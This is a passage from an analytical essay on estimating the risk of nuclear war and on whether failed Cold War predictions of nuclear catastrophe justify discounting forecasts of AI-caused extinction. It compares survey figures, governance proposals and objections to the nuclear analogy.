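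These doubts also apply to a common argument for pessimism. In *On Assessing the Risk of Nuclear War*, Scouras (2021) points out that with any constant annual risk above zero, the chance of eventual nuclear use approaches 100 percent. Bunn warns that even an annual risk of one in a thousand adds up. If it stays constant, it amounts to about 10 percent over a century and 63 percent over a thousand years. Neither figure applies if people keep reducing the risk, as Anders hoped they would.

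### Whether survivors can trust the record

A selection effect is a bias that arises because only survivors can look at the record. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, explain it with the history of life. Life on Earth has survived for nearly four billion years, but this by itself cannot show that catastrophes that sterilise whole planets are rare. Intelligent observers may need about that long to evolve. If so, all observers will look back on an unbroken history of life, even if the average planet's neighbourhood suffers such a catastrophe every 10,000 years, because sterilised planets have no observers.

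Tegmark and Bostrom avoid the problem by using the date Earth formed. If sterilising catastrophes were common, most observers would live on planets that formed early, before a catastrophe could reach them. Earth formed rather late, about nine billion years after the Big Bang. From this they calculate that a habitable planet suffers such a catastrophe at most about once in a billion years. They add that their limit does not apply to disasters, such as nuclear annihilation, that people can cause only with certain technologies.

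Ćirković (2007), in *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem*, gives a formula for the size of the bias. If a certain catastrophe had probability *P* of striking during some past period, and humans had probability *Q* of surviving it, then the probability that people alive today have it in their past is *PQ* / (1 − *P* + *PQ*). This is smaller than *P* whenever survival was uncertain. If *P* is 50 percent and *Q* is 10 percent, the result is about 9 percent, so people who took their own past as typical would underestimate the danger by a factor of 5.5. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue in *Anthropic Shadow* that, for this reason, estimates based on observed frequencies are too low for catastrophes that observers might not survive, such as large asteroid impacts or supervolcano eruptions. They use "shadow" to mean the histories that nobody could be alive to observe.

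In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), the philosopher Teruji Thomas denies that the anthropic shadow distorts estimates of risk. He accepts that, to survivors, the past will on average look safer than it was. But survival is also evidence that the risk was low, and he argues that the two effects cancel out.

Suppose the chance of a catastrophe in some past period was either 10 percent or 50 percent, and humans had a 10 percent chance of surviving one. We find no trace of a catastrophe. If we ignore the shadow, that outcome was 90 percent likely if the risk was low and 50 percent likely if it was high, so it favours the low risk by 1.8 to 1. Believers in the shadow reply that survivors would probably find a clean record in either case. Among survivors, the chance of a clean record is 99 percent if the risk was low and 91 percent if it was high, a ratio of only 1.09 to 1. But the chance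 that humans survived the period at all was 91 percent with the low risk and 55 percent with the high one, a ratio of 1.65 to 1. Multiplying the two ratios gives 1.8 again, so correcting for the shadow does not change the result.

This answer works only if people may treat their own survival as evidence. Someone who thinks they could not have observed anything else may refuse to count it, which leaves them with only the 1.09. Thomas replies that our beliefs should depend on the evidence we have, whether or not we could easily have had different evidence. Someone killed overnight by a poisonous dinner could not observe that they had died, but waking up is still a reason to think that the dinner was not poisonous.

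Garisto (2020), in *How to Select Observers*, shows why people's intuitions about such cases differ. Suppose one urn holds two numbered balls and another holds six, and someone picks an urn at random and draws ball number 2. The chance that it came from the small urn is three in four, because number 2 is a likelier draw there. Now suppose that eight prisoners fill one block of two cells and another of six, and a prisoner learns that he is in a cell numbered 2. Each block has one such cell, so he should consider both blocks equally likely. The numbers are the same in both cases, but only the first involves a random choice between the two groups. Garisto was writing about whether our early place in human history means that humanity will end soon. He advises anyone who invokes or dismisses an observer selection effect to state how the observer came to be there, and this advice also applies to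 the anthropic shadow.

For nuclear war, the dispute hardly matters, because most nuclear wars would leave people alive to record them. The 1945 bombings left many witnesses, and an exchange between India and Pakistan would too. Even Tegmark, who describes summers about 20°C colder in the main farming regions after a war between the United States and Russia, writes of a remnant of humanity that has to cope with armed gangs. In Ćirković's formula, if the chance of a nuclear war (*P*) is 50 percent and the chance that humanity survives it (*Q*) is 90 percent, the probability that people today have a nuclear war in their past is 47 percent instead of 50, which would barely change any estimate.

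A defender of the shadow could answer that a nuclear war need not kill everyone to bias the record. If a war had a 50 percent chance of happening and would halve the number of people alive afterwards, only a third of all the people who might look back would have a war in their past. This bias is larger, but it applies only if we should think of ourselves as random members of all the populations that might have existed, and Thomas's cancellation would then apply to it too.

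The selection effect is strongest for the fact that humanity still exists, because nobody would be left to notice if it didn't. The absence of any nuclear attack since Nagasaki is better evidence, because people could easily have been alive to observe one.

### How long a peace has to last

There is no earlier record of nuclear war to compare with the years since 1945, but there is one of wars between states. Historians call the period since the Second World War the long peace because it has had few large wars between states. *Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2018) tests whether this peace shows that large wars have become less likely. It finds that the historical data are consistent with the likelihood having stayed the same over two hundred years, and concludes that the long peace may be much more fragile than its proponents believe.

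Clauset uses a model that goes back to the English scientist Lewis Fry Richardson, in which wars break out at random at a steady average rate and vary enormously in size. Such a process produces long quiet spells by chance. In *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (2019), Clauset asked how long the present spell would have to last before it would be unlikely to arise by chance. He simulated many future sequences of wars at the old rate and compared them with a future in which large wars kept breaking out only once every 12.8 years, as they had since 1945. The two became distinguishable, by the usual 95 percent standard, only after another hundred years. Even if no large war had begun after 2003, when his data end, the wait would have been only a few decades shorter.

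In an interview for Nautilus' *Here's Why Our Postwar Long Peace Is Fragile*, Clauset gave the range as 100 to 140 more years. He added that a model that included where wars happened, who fought them and why might need less time. *Forecasting* (2020), a review of forecasting research, says that a few decades of relative peace mean "nothing statistically". It quotes a writer whose country had just ended nearly forty years of peace, and who still took that peace as evidence that wars were becoming less frequent.

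Other researchers get different results by measuring war differently. In *On the decline of war*, Spagat and van Weezel (2018) count battle deaths per 100,000 people in the world instead of total deaths, to measure how likely a random person is to die in a war. The world's population has grown so much that a war of a given size now kills a smaller share of it. *Decline of war or end of positive check?* (2020) lists dates at which various studies have found a possible change. The dates for wars between states include 1950 and 1965. Studies of a broader set of wars also point to about 1950, though one of them considered the 1830s, 1910 and 1994 as well.

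None of these dates shows why a change happened. A break around 1950 would fit both Mueller's explanation, the memory of the Second World War, and Waltz's, the bomb, while a break in 1965 might reflect what governments learned from the Cuban missile crisis. Clauset's failure to detect a change also doesn't show that nothing changed. If large wars had become half as likely in 1945, his method might not detect the change until the next century. But his work shows that a single peaceful period can establish little, even with nearly two centuries of wars for comparison.

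### What experts think the risk is

Expert estimates might supply the annual risk of nuclear war, which the record cannot. The largest survey of nuclear specialists on this question is by Williams and colleagues, who in 2024 asked 110 experts, 41 superforecasters (people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments) and 401 members of the public how likely it was that nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people within a five-year period by 2045. The median answer was 5 percent among experts, 1 percent among superforecasters and 10 percent among the public. Williams and colleagues also collected earlier surveys, and the table shows how likely 81 years without the event in question would be at each estimated rate.

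| Who and when | Event | Median | Approximate annual risk | Chance of 81 years without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 nuclear experts, 1997 | Nuclear weapons used in combat by 2047 | 29% | 0.7% | 58% |
| 79 security experts, 2005 | Nuclear attack within ten years | 20% | 2.2% | 16% |
| 12 experts, 2022 | Nuclear weapons cut world population by a tenth by 2100 | 8% | 0.11% | 91% |
| 88 superforecasters, 2022 | The same | 4% | 0.05% | 96% |
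| 110 experts, 2024 | More than 10 million deaths by 2045 | 5% | 0.24% | 82% |
| 41 superforecasters, 2024 | The same | 1% | 0.05% | 96% |
| 401 members of the public, 2024 | The same | 10% | 0.5% | 67% |

The record since 1945 does not refute any of these estimates, not even the 2.2 percent from 2005, although the ten years that forecast covered passed without a nuclear attack. The rows are not strictly comparable because they cover different events, and a single nuclear strike is more likely than a war that kills 10 million people. In 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine, *Russia-Ukraine Conflict* put the chance of a full-scale nuclear war beginning that year at 0.35 percent and described this as similar to the annual risk during the Cold War.

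Estimates varied widely around the medians. A quarter of the 2024 experts gave 1 percent or less for the period to 2045, and another quarter gave 18.5 percent or more. That is a range of about 0.05 to 1 percent a year, which nearly covers both the risk that the reader in the earlier example expected from understanding and the risk she expected from blindness. Participants who gave low estimates mentioned that nobody had used a nuclear weapon since 1945, so anyone who combines their estimates with the record of peace is partly counting the same evidence twice.

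The Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) found even larger differences. In 2024 its researchers asked 36 experts, including nuclear specialists and skilled forecasters, to consider imaginary crises in 2029. Each crisis began with 25 deaths, and the participants estimated how likely it was to pass through further stages, from another hundred deaths to a nuclear strike on an American state. Giving each of five steps a 10 percent chance makes the likelihood of that strike 1 in 100,000, while giving each step 1 percent makes it 1 in 10 billion. For one crisis involving China, the estimates differed by a factor of a hundred billion billion. Specialists and forecasters did not differ systematically. The researchers explain that forecasters usually improve by checking their predictions against events, and there have been too few nuclear crises for that. Scouras similarly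 considers existing estimates of nuclear risk questionable because they rest on intuition or very simple analysis.

Rough estimates can still affect what governments do. The journalist Bob Woodward, whom the Carnegie researchers cite, reported that in autumn 2022 American intelligence agencies saw a 50 percent chance that Vladimir Putin would order the use of tactical nuclear weapons if Ukrainian forces encircled Russian troops in Kherson. President Biden spoke of "Armageddon", and his administration began a diplomatic campaign to warn Moscow of the consequences. The Russian army withdrew from Kherson that November, so nobody learned whether the estimate was right. If the warnings helped restrain Putin, the estimate also helped make a nuclear strike less likely.

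More recent surveys suggest growing concern about war, though their questions weren't specifically about nuclear weapons. Bormann (2025) asked 210 social scientists about the chance of war between Russia and a member of the European Union, and their median answer was 15 percent. In a United Nations survey of about 1,300 people from government, business, universities and other organisations, 76 percent expected much of humanity to feel the effects of a large-scale war within seven years, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN survey shows rising fears of major war* (2026).

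Williams and colleagues cite polls of American adults in which 34 percent thought a nuclear war within ten years was very or fairly likely in February 2022, and 67 percent thought so two years later. If the respondents meant what they said, most of those in the later poll expected a nuclear war and went on living much as before, which is how Anders said apocalypse-blind people would behave. But people can easily tell a pollster that war is likely without believing it, and many of them may have done so.

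## What failed predictions of nuclear war say about forecasts of AI extinction

An AI extinction forecast is a stated probability that advanced AI will cause human extinction, usually by a given date. Several writers argue that we should discount these forecasts because distinguished people once predicted nuclear war just as confidently, and it never happened.

Bailey (2023), in *Don't 'Pause' A.I. Research*, gives the clearest version of this argument. He writes that people are "terrible at foresight", especially about apocalypses, and his list of failed predictions begins with the philosopher Bertrand Russell's on nuclear war. The list also includes the biologist Paul Ehrlich, who predicted that hundreds of millions would die of famine in the 1970s, and S. Dillon Ripley of the Smithsonian Institution, who expected three-quarters of all animal species to die out before 2000. Bailey concludes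 that readers should take fears about AI "with a grain of salt" and that companies should not pause their research. He was writing about GPT-4, which newer models have long since surpassed, but his argument does not depend on what any one model can do.

James Lewis of CSIS, a Washington think tank, likewise calls AI "the latest in a series of panics" in *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*. Neither he nor Bailey counts the warnings that came true, so their lists cannot show how often warnings fail. Lewis even includes a warning that was partly right. In 2019 a pundit expected the next pandemic to kill tens of millions very quickly, and Lewis answers that Covid-19 killed 7 million over three years. But a pandemic did begin almost immediately, and 7 million is roughly the confirmed death count, which is well below most estimates of the true toll.

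Ben Landau-Taylor's essay *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (Palladium, 2026) makes a more careful case. He dates popular fear of technological doom to the years after the First World War. In 1932 Stanley Baldwin, a former British prime minister, warned that air power would wipe out European civilisation in the next war. In the war that followed, bombers burned whole cities, but civilisation survived, and within about a decade more people lived in Tokyo, Hiroshima and Nagasaki than before the war. Landau-Taylor sees the same pattern in later fears of fallout, nuclear winter, overpopulation, pollution and global warming. Each time, he argues, intellectuals showed that a catastrophe was possible in principle and then jumped to the claim that it was close, and the public lost interest after twenty or thirty years. He grants that each prediction "has its own internal reasoning" and should be judged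 separately, so he offers the pattern as a reason to demand a complete argument about AI, not as a refutation of the prediction.

But the predictions Landau-Taylor cites failed for different reasons. Baldwin was right that war would come but wrong about how much it would destroy. The nuclear predictions failed because there was no war, so their failure is not evidence of how bad one would have been. The prediction that cities would choke on pollution failed partly because, as Landau-Taylor himself recounts, most wealthy countries made industry install filters and treat its waste, a response the forecasters had left out.

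### Whether nuclear war was a false alarm

The sceptics also disagree about how dangerous nuclear weapons are. Landau-Taylor thinks the fear of nuclear apocalypse was exaggerated from the start, while Lewis calls nuclear weapons the only technology ever built that could cause an existential catastrophe. The psychologist Steven Pinker, in an essay adapted from his book *Enlightenment Now*, compares the fear that AI will annihilate us to the Y2K panic, when experts warned that computers would fail on 1 January 2000. But he counts nuclear war among the real threats that are far from solved. *The 100-Year Extinction Panic Is Back, Right on Schedule*, by a scholar of Western fears about human extinction, finds reason for optimism in the history of such panics, but also treats the nuclear fears of the Cold War as a response to real threats.

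Anyone who believes the nuclear danger was real cannot also cite it as a false alarm, so only someone who agrees with Landau-Taylor about the bomb can use it as he does. Lewis and Pinker have to explain what kept the danger from becoming a disaster. If their explanation is that people acted or were lucky, the nuclear case gives them little reason to dismiss the next warning.

In Pinker's Y2K example, governments and companies spent about a hundred billion dollars on reprogramming, and the programmers took credit when nothing happened. But many countries and small businesses that had made no preparations had no trouble either, which is good evidence that the warning was a false alarm rather than a self-defeating prophecy. Nobody can make the same comparison for nuclear war, because there was no second Cold War in which governments ignored the danger.

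### What Snow, Russell and von Neumann predicted

In his published 1960 address, *The Moral Un-Neutrality of Science*, C. P. Snow made a more limited prediction than the "mathematical certainty" of thermonuclear war that Schelling recalled. Snow described two possible futures. In one, the nuclear powers accept restrictions on their weapons, beginning with an agreement to stop testing them, and the world runs what he calls a finite risk. In the other, they reach no agreement on tests, the arms race accelerates and other countries join in. In that case, he expected China and several other states to have stocks of bombs within six years, and wrote, "Within, at the most, ten years, some of those bombs are going off." He allowed for accident, folly or madness as the cause, so a single accidental explosion would have proved him right.

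Governments agreed on only a partial test ban in 1963, China tested its first bomb the next year, and the superpowers kept adding warheads until the 1980s. On a strict reading, Snow's forecast was never tested, because it applied only if governments reached no agreement. But he expected explosions because of the number of weapons and of states that owned them, and the number of weapons rose enormously without one going off by accident or in war.

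Snow also had no basis for his date. He argued that if enough states have enough bombs, some will eventually explode, which may be true but does not show when. To be 95 percent sure of an explosion within ten years, he would have needed an annual risk of about 26 percent, and nothing in his argument supports that figure. Landau-Taylor describes this jump from possible to imminent.

Snow later made a similar forecast about food. According to Time (1968), he predicted a "major catastrophe" before 2000, in which rich countries would be surrounded by a sea of famine unless three great tasks were under way by then. One task was for rich countries to give perhaps as much as 20 percent of their national product to poor ones for fifteen years. Poor countries did grow much more food, as he had urged, but rich countries never gave close to that much aid. There were terrible famines before 2000, but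 no sea of famine. Because the world did not meet Snow's conditions and the catastrophe still did not come, this forecast failed more clearly than his nuclear one.

In a 1963 Playboy interview that Bailey quotes, Russell said that the human race "may well become extinct before the end of the century" and put the odds at about three to one against survival. He prefaced the figure with "Speaking as a mathematician", though such odds come from judgement, not mathematics. Spread evenly over the 37 years to 2000, they amount to an annual extinction risk of about 3.7 percent, and the risk of a nuclear war that some people survived would have been higher still. The quoted odds are unconditional, but Russell was campaigning against the bomb at the time, so he presumably believed that people could improve them.

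John von Neumann, the mathematician who pioneered game theory, is the hardest case to judge. Tertrais writes in Inference that von Neumann, like many other Cold War theorists, believed that deterrence could not last long and that nuclear war was certain, but he gives no date for this belief and does not quote von Neumann. If von Neumann did think war was certain within a few decades, he was further wrong than Russell, who left humanity one chance in four.

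### What each explanation of the peace implies

If people avoided nuclear war because they understood the danger, the forecasters' mistake was to leave out how people would respond. Their forecasts may still have been right about what would happen if governments carried on as before. AI forecasters can avoid this mistake by giving two probabilities of extinction, one assuming that the world responds adequately and one assuming that it doesn't.

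Suppose the risk of extinction from AI is 30 percent without an adequate response and 2 percent with one. If the chance of an adequate response is *r*, the overall risk is *r* × 2% + (1 − *r*) × 30%. When *r* is 50 percent, the overall risk is 16 percent. A reader who concludes from the nuclear record that people usually respond adequately to such dangers might raise *r* to 70 percent, which lowers the overall risk to about 10 percent. These numbers are only an illustration, because the chance of an adequate response to AI depends on much more than the nuclear record.

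If luck explains the peace, the same record instead suggests that people did not respond adequately to nuclear weapons and survived anyway. She might then lower the odds of a response to AI to 30 percent, which would raise the overall risk to about 22 percent.

Luck also makes the failed predictions weak evidence of bad judgement. Someone who warns that a drunk driver will probably crash has not reasoned badly if the driver gets home. Even taken at face value, Russell's odds left a 25 percent chance of survival. An imaginary optimist who put that chance at 95 percent would have rated survival 3.8 times as likely, so a reader who had trusted both equally should now give the optimist 79 percent of her confidence. This counts against Russell's judgement, but not heavily. Adding Snow's and von Neumann's failed predictions does not triple the evidence, because all three were about the same Cold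 War, which had only one outcome. Forecasts of extinction have all failed so far, which is unsurprising because nobody would be left to record one that came true.

The sceptic's case for discounting AI forecasts is strongest if nuclear war was never likely. In that case Snow and Russell misjudged the danger, and a reader may suspect that AI forecasters have done the same. She might cut the 30 percent to 10 percent and change nothing else, which lowers the overall risk at even odds to 6 percent.

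| Reading of the nuclear record | Risk without a response | Odds of a response | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| None applied | 30% | 50% | 16% |
| Understanding | 30% | 70% | about 10% |
| Luck | 30% | 30% | about 22% |
| War was never likely | 10% | 50% | 6% |

A reader who found the last three readings equally plausible would reach an estimate of about 13 percent. On these invented numbers, decades without nuclear war justify lowering a serious forecast somewhat, but not to a negligible level.

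On the last reading, how much to discount AI forecasts also depends on why the nuclear forecasters were wrong. If Waltz and Mueller are right, they overlooked how many reasons leaders had to avoid a war. AI forecasters deserve the same discount only if they overlook something similar. There is some evidence that they do. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found that few consider politics, infrastructure, the power of technology companies or what people in society might do. But their search dates from September 2024 and covered academic papers, not the forecasts that reach newspapers.

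Bailey uses the failed predictions to argue against a pause, but a pause is one possible response to the danger. If nuclear war was avoided because people responded, the failed predictions undercut his argument. A reader who accepts the 10 percent figure but decides that nobody needs to act has removed the reason for the low figure, and should go back to 30 percent.

Exaggerated warnings also do harm. Pinker points out that fear of a mythical "missile gap" helped set off the arms race of the 1960s, and he worries that people who think humanity is doomed will see no point in making sacrifices to save it. Forecasters would meet part of this objection if they estimated the risk both with and without a response to the danger, because readers could see how much their efforts might achieve.

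### AI extinction forecasts in late 2026

Most of the figures that sceptics now attack come from individuals. In September 2026 the head of alignment science at the AI company Anthropic wrote on X that he and his colleagues believed AI could kill all humans. He personally put the chance at more than 10 percent within the next decade. He wrote this after a colleague resigned over similar concerns, according to CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026). *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) describes the questions that followed about "p(doom)", the industry's shorthand for the probability that AI ends in catastrophe.

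Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, objects that such numbers sound scientific but have no data behind them. The objection is fair, and it applies equally to Russell when he spoke as a mathematician. But it does not show that the danger is small, because a forecaster without data can guess too low as easily as too high. Shendruk also writes at one point that the 10 percent is for 2030, although a decade from September 2026 ends in 2036. The same figure would be much more alarming over four years.

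On 26 November Nikola Jurkovic, a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI systems for serious risks, published an open letter to his family. Faisal (2026), in *AI Researcher Warns Humanity Faces a 'Coin Toss' on Survival by 2030*, quotes him as writing that "absent a substantial deliberate slowdown" of frontier AI development, humanity has about a 50 percent chance of being "destroyed or disempowered" by the end of 2030. The headline of Deccan Chronicle's *AI Poses 50% Risk to Humanity by 2030, Researcher Warns* (2026) leaves out the condition. The 50 percent applies only if the world does not respond with such a slowdown, so it is not Jurkovic's overall estimate. It is also not strictly an extinction forecast, since humanity could be disempowered and survive.

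Surveys give lower figures. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts spent months making forecasts and trying to persuade one another. Hadshar reports that the median superforecaster put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38 percent, and the median domain expert put it at 3 percent. For extinction from any cause, the figures were 1 and 6 percent, according to 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. The superforecasters at the time thought nuclear weapons were more likely than AI to cause a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity by 2100. They put the chance at 4 percent for nuclear weapons and 2.13 percent for AI, according to *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*.

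The following year AI Impacts, a research group, wrote to about 20,000 people who had published at leading AI venues, and 2,778 answered. The median chance of human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment was 5 percent on most versions of the question and 10 percent on one. AI Impacts' *FAQ* notes that researchers who had hardly thought about the subject also gave a median of 5 percent, so a few worried respondents probably didn't push the result up. This also makes the figure less informative, because people may write "5 percent" when they mean "unlikely, but who knows". AI Impacts advises readers to treat the answers as rough estimates, but adds that governments act on guesses about the future whether or not anyone writes them down.

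The Forecasting Research Institute's newest figures, in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), come from a panel it surveyed in May and June 2026. The panel estimated the chance that an AI-related catastrophe kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. It made separate forecasts for slow and rapid progress in AI up to 2030.

| Who and when | Event | By | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
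| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction from AI | 2100 | 0.38% |
| Domain experts, 2022 | Extinction from AI | 2100 | 3% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or severe, permanent disempowerment | Varied | 5% or 10% |
| Median expert, 2026, slow progress | AI catastrophe kills over 10% of people | 2030 / 2100 | 0.08% / 2% |
| Median expert, 2026, rapid progress | AI catastrophe kills over 10% of people | 2030 / 2100 | 1% / 10% |
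| Anthropic's head of alignment science, 2026 | AI kills all humans | About 2036 | Over 10% |
| Jurkovic, 2026 | Humanity destroyed or disempowered, if no slowdown | End of 2030 | About 50% |

Only three rows are about extinction alone, and a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity is more likely than one that kills everyone. Even so, the disagreement is very large. The Forecasting Research Institute reports on another of its projects, in which 22 people who disagreed about AI worked together on the question. The concerned participants put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 percent, and the sceptics put it at 0.12 percent. Past accuracy does not settle who is right. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compares the 2022 forecasts with events on 38 questions that had answers by mid-2025, and finds that experts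 and superforecasters did about equally well overall.

The failed predictions of nuclear war are a reason to discount some of these estimates more than others. Russell and Snow were prominent individuals making striking public statements, so their predictions are more comparable to those of Jurkovic or the Anthropic researcher than to the median of a survey. Superforecasters pay close attention to how often similar predictions have failed, so many of them had probably lowered their estimates accordingly before they answered.

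Some forecasters have also allowed for a response. In the 2026 panel, some participants expected smaller disasters to prompt protective rules before AI could kill a tenth of humanity. The median expert gave a 50 percent chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Anyone who lowers these forecasts because people will respond counts the response twice. In the earlier illustration, a reader who mistook the overall 16 percent for the risk without a response, and then allowed for a 70 percent chance of one, would get about 6 percent instead of 10.

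### When powerful AI arrives is a separate question

Snow and Russell wrote about weapons that already existed, so they only had to predict whether anyone would use them. Anyone forecasting AI extinction also has to predict when people will build systems capable of causing it. The failed nuclear predictions are therefore no evidence about the speed of AI progress.

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, forecast that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. It also gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI would outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. These forecasts are about ability, so someone could accept them and still think extinction very unlikely. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update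 Their AI Timelines* (2026), based on answers from April and May, gives a later median date of 2050 for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across the board.

An extinction forecast can change when the expected arrival date of AI changes, even if nobody's view of the danger does. If a forecaster gives a 50 percent chance that such AI arrives by 2030 and a 20 percent chance that it then causes extinction by that date, her forecast for 2030 is 10 percent. If she raises the chance of arrival to 90 percent, her forecast rises to 18 percent. Likewise, in the 2026 panel, the median expert's estimate for 2100 was five times higher with rapid progress than with slow progress.

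Landau-Taylor complains that the prophets of AI doom protect themselves with qualifications. The scenario's title named 2027, but its authors later stressed that this was only their most likely year and that their median dates ran from 2028 to 2032. He is right that a date with enough qualifications can never be proved wrong. But failed prophets usually postpone their dates, and this group has since moved its dates earlier.

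Jurkovic's forecast and the AI Futures Project's both depend on there being no substantial deliberate slowdown in AI development. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of the researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. If governments or companies do slow it down, and people are alive and in charge of their affairs in 2031, Jurkovic's forecast of even odds will be as untested as Snow's forecast about nuclear bombs. If nobody slows down and nothing terrible happens, Jurkovic will have been either too pessimistic or lucky, and we won't be able to tell which from one outcome.

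## Whether nuclear restraint is a precedent for AI

Suppose that human restraint did prevent nuclear war. Some people who fear extinction from AI take this as a reason for hope. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) argue that superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, would kill everyone if anyone built it with present methods. They want governments to ban its development worldwide, and their last chapter offers the Cold War as evidence that governments can do such things.

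In their view, people who expected a nuclear war in the 1950s were right about the weapons but "wrong about humanity's ability to decide not to die". They guess that war was avoided mainly because, for the first time, everyone with the power to choose it expected to suffer personally if it came. They also credit the negotiators, the treaties and the hotline, and write that people who saw the world heading for destruction "worked to un-write a fate already written". This is close to Dupuy's advice to treat catastrophe as fated in order to prevent it. Like Anders, they end by saying they hope to be wrong.

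Their explanation combines Waltz's argument about fear of retaliation with Nye's about learning, but it leaves little room for luck. They mention the submarine B-59 as a close call, yet what prevented disaster there may have been one officer's good judgement or a signalman getting stuck in a hatch, and it is hard to count either as humanity's decision.

*Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, a page on the book's website, adds the example of North Korea, which built nuclear weapons in defiance of international law but has not used them, because it understands that nobody would win. The example only partly supports the argument, because a ban on superintelligence would have to stop countries from building it, and other countries failed to stop North Korea from building the bomb.

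### Objections to the comparison

Comparisons between AI and nuclear weapons became common in 2023. Leading scientists signed a statement that named extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and the UN secretary-general proposed an AI equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024). Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear weapons. Critics of the comparison object that AI has uses throughout the economy and is hard to detect, that private companies develop it, and that experts disagree about its risks. Hatz replies that finding out why a nuclear policy would fail for AI is also a lesson.

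AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* calls the analogy "conceptually flawed", chiefly because AI is a general-purpose technology. A state that gives up the bomb can still have nuclear power stations, but a ban on advanced AI research might also deprive it of medicines and economic growth.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to the forecast itself. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they call a risk speculative if further research might show that it is zero. For example, early in 2025 astronomers gave an asteroid about a 2 percent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and later measurements settled the question. Nuclear war is not speculative in this sense, since nobody doubts that it could happen. But Narayanan and Kapoor think catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI pursues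 aims its makers did not intend, is the most speculative of the risks they discuss. They expect organisations to discover that a system is unreliable long before trusting it with anything important.

Being speculative is no reason to ignore a risk, since it can still turn out to be large. But the risk from AI is more speculative than the risk from nuclear weapons was. Kennedy and Khrushchev agreed about what a hydrogen bomb would do to Moscow or Washington, even though they disagreed about a great deal else.

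### A demonstration, and ruin for the user

The norm against using nuclear weapons developed among people who had seen photographs of Hiroshima. Nobody could learn from a comparable demonstration of extinction, whether by AI or by nuclear war, because nobody would survive it. But people who had seen one burned city could imagine a hundred. Getting from the AI failures so far to human extinction takes a larger step of imagination, from a system that misbehaves to one that nobody can stop.

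The years before Hiroshima may therefore be a closer parallel to AI than the years after it. From 1938, physicists knew that an atomic bomb was theoretically possible. The physicist Leó Szilárd urged his colleagues to keep their fission research secret and warned officials of the danger. One study that Hatz reviews finds that his efforts had limited or ambiguous success at best. Another describes how Soviet spies got past the secrecy of the Manhattan Project. Physicists who foresaw the weapon still built it, but they were working during a world war and feared a German bomb, so their experience does not prove that warnings always fail.

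Fear of their own ruin also restrains AI developers less than it restrains generals, because a nuclear attack never offered rewards like those of AI. Yudkowsky and Soares compare AI companies to climbers on a ladder in the dark. Each rung pays five times as much as the one below, from 10 billion dollars to 50 billion and then 250 billion, but the top rung explodes and kills everyone, and nobody knows which rung that is.

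The risk a leader will accept depends heavily on the prize. The leader who wanted his neighbour's province valued it at 1 and his own ruin at 100, so he accepted a risk of at most about 1 percent. If superintelligence is worth 20 to him, he will accept a risk of up to about 17 percent. The book's website concedes that a government might be reckless enough to go ahead if it saw a 95 percent chance of wealth and power and a 5 percent chance of killing everyone. On these invented values, the government would expect to gain 19 and lose 5, whereas the province at the same odds would bring an expected gain of only 0.95 for the same expected loss.

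*If Anyone Builds It* answers that the real odds are far worse than 95 to 5, because nobody is close to being able to control a superintelligence, so nobody would collect the prize. If leaders believed this, Waltz's reasoning would apply to AI as well, and even a callous ruler would hold back. But the nuclear precedent is then reassuring only about leaders who accept the book's conclusion, and it does little to help predict what people who put the danger at 5 percent will do.

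Competition makes holding back even less attractive. A president who does not attack avoids the war he would have started, but a company that stops building AI may barely reduce the danger, because its rivals carry on. An executive who puts the chance of disaster at 20 percent for his own project and 40 percent for his rival's can tell himself that he is protecting everyone by finishing first.

### Counting the makers and the materials

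Only nine states have nuclear weapons, and enriching uranium takes large, specialised plants. Kapoor and Narayanan argue in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026) that this physical bottleneck made non-proliferation at least somewhat enforceable. They see no such bottleneck for AI, because the main techniques are widely known and rivals can match the best systems within months.

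Chips are the nearest equivalent. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky and Soares work, outlines in its *Summary* (2026) a draft treaty between the United States and China that other states could join. MIRI notes that Nvidia designs most AI chips and that TSMC makes them on machines built only by ASML. Governments would move any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about half a million dollars in 2025, into monitored buildings. They would also ban training any AI with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. By 2025, developers had already trained about thirty models with more than ten times as many, so the treaty would force them back to training runs smaller than the one for GPT-4, which came out in 2023.

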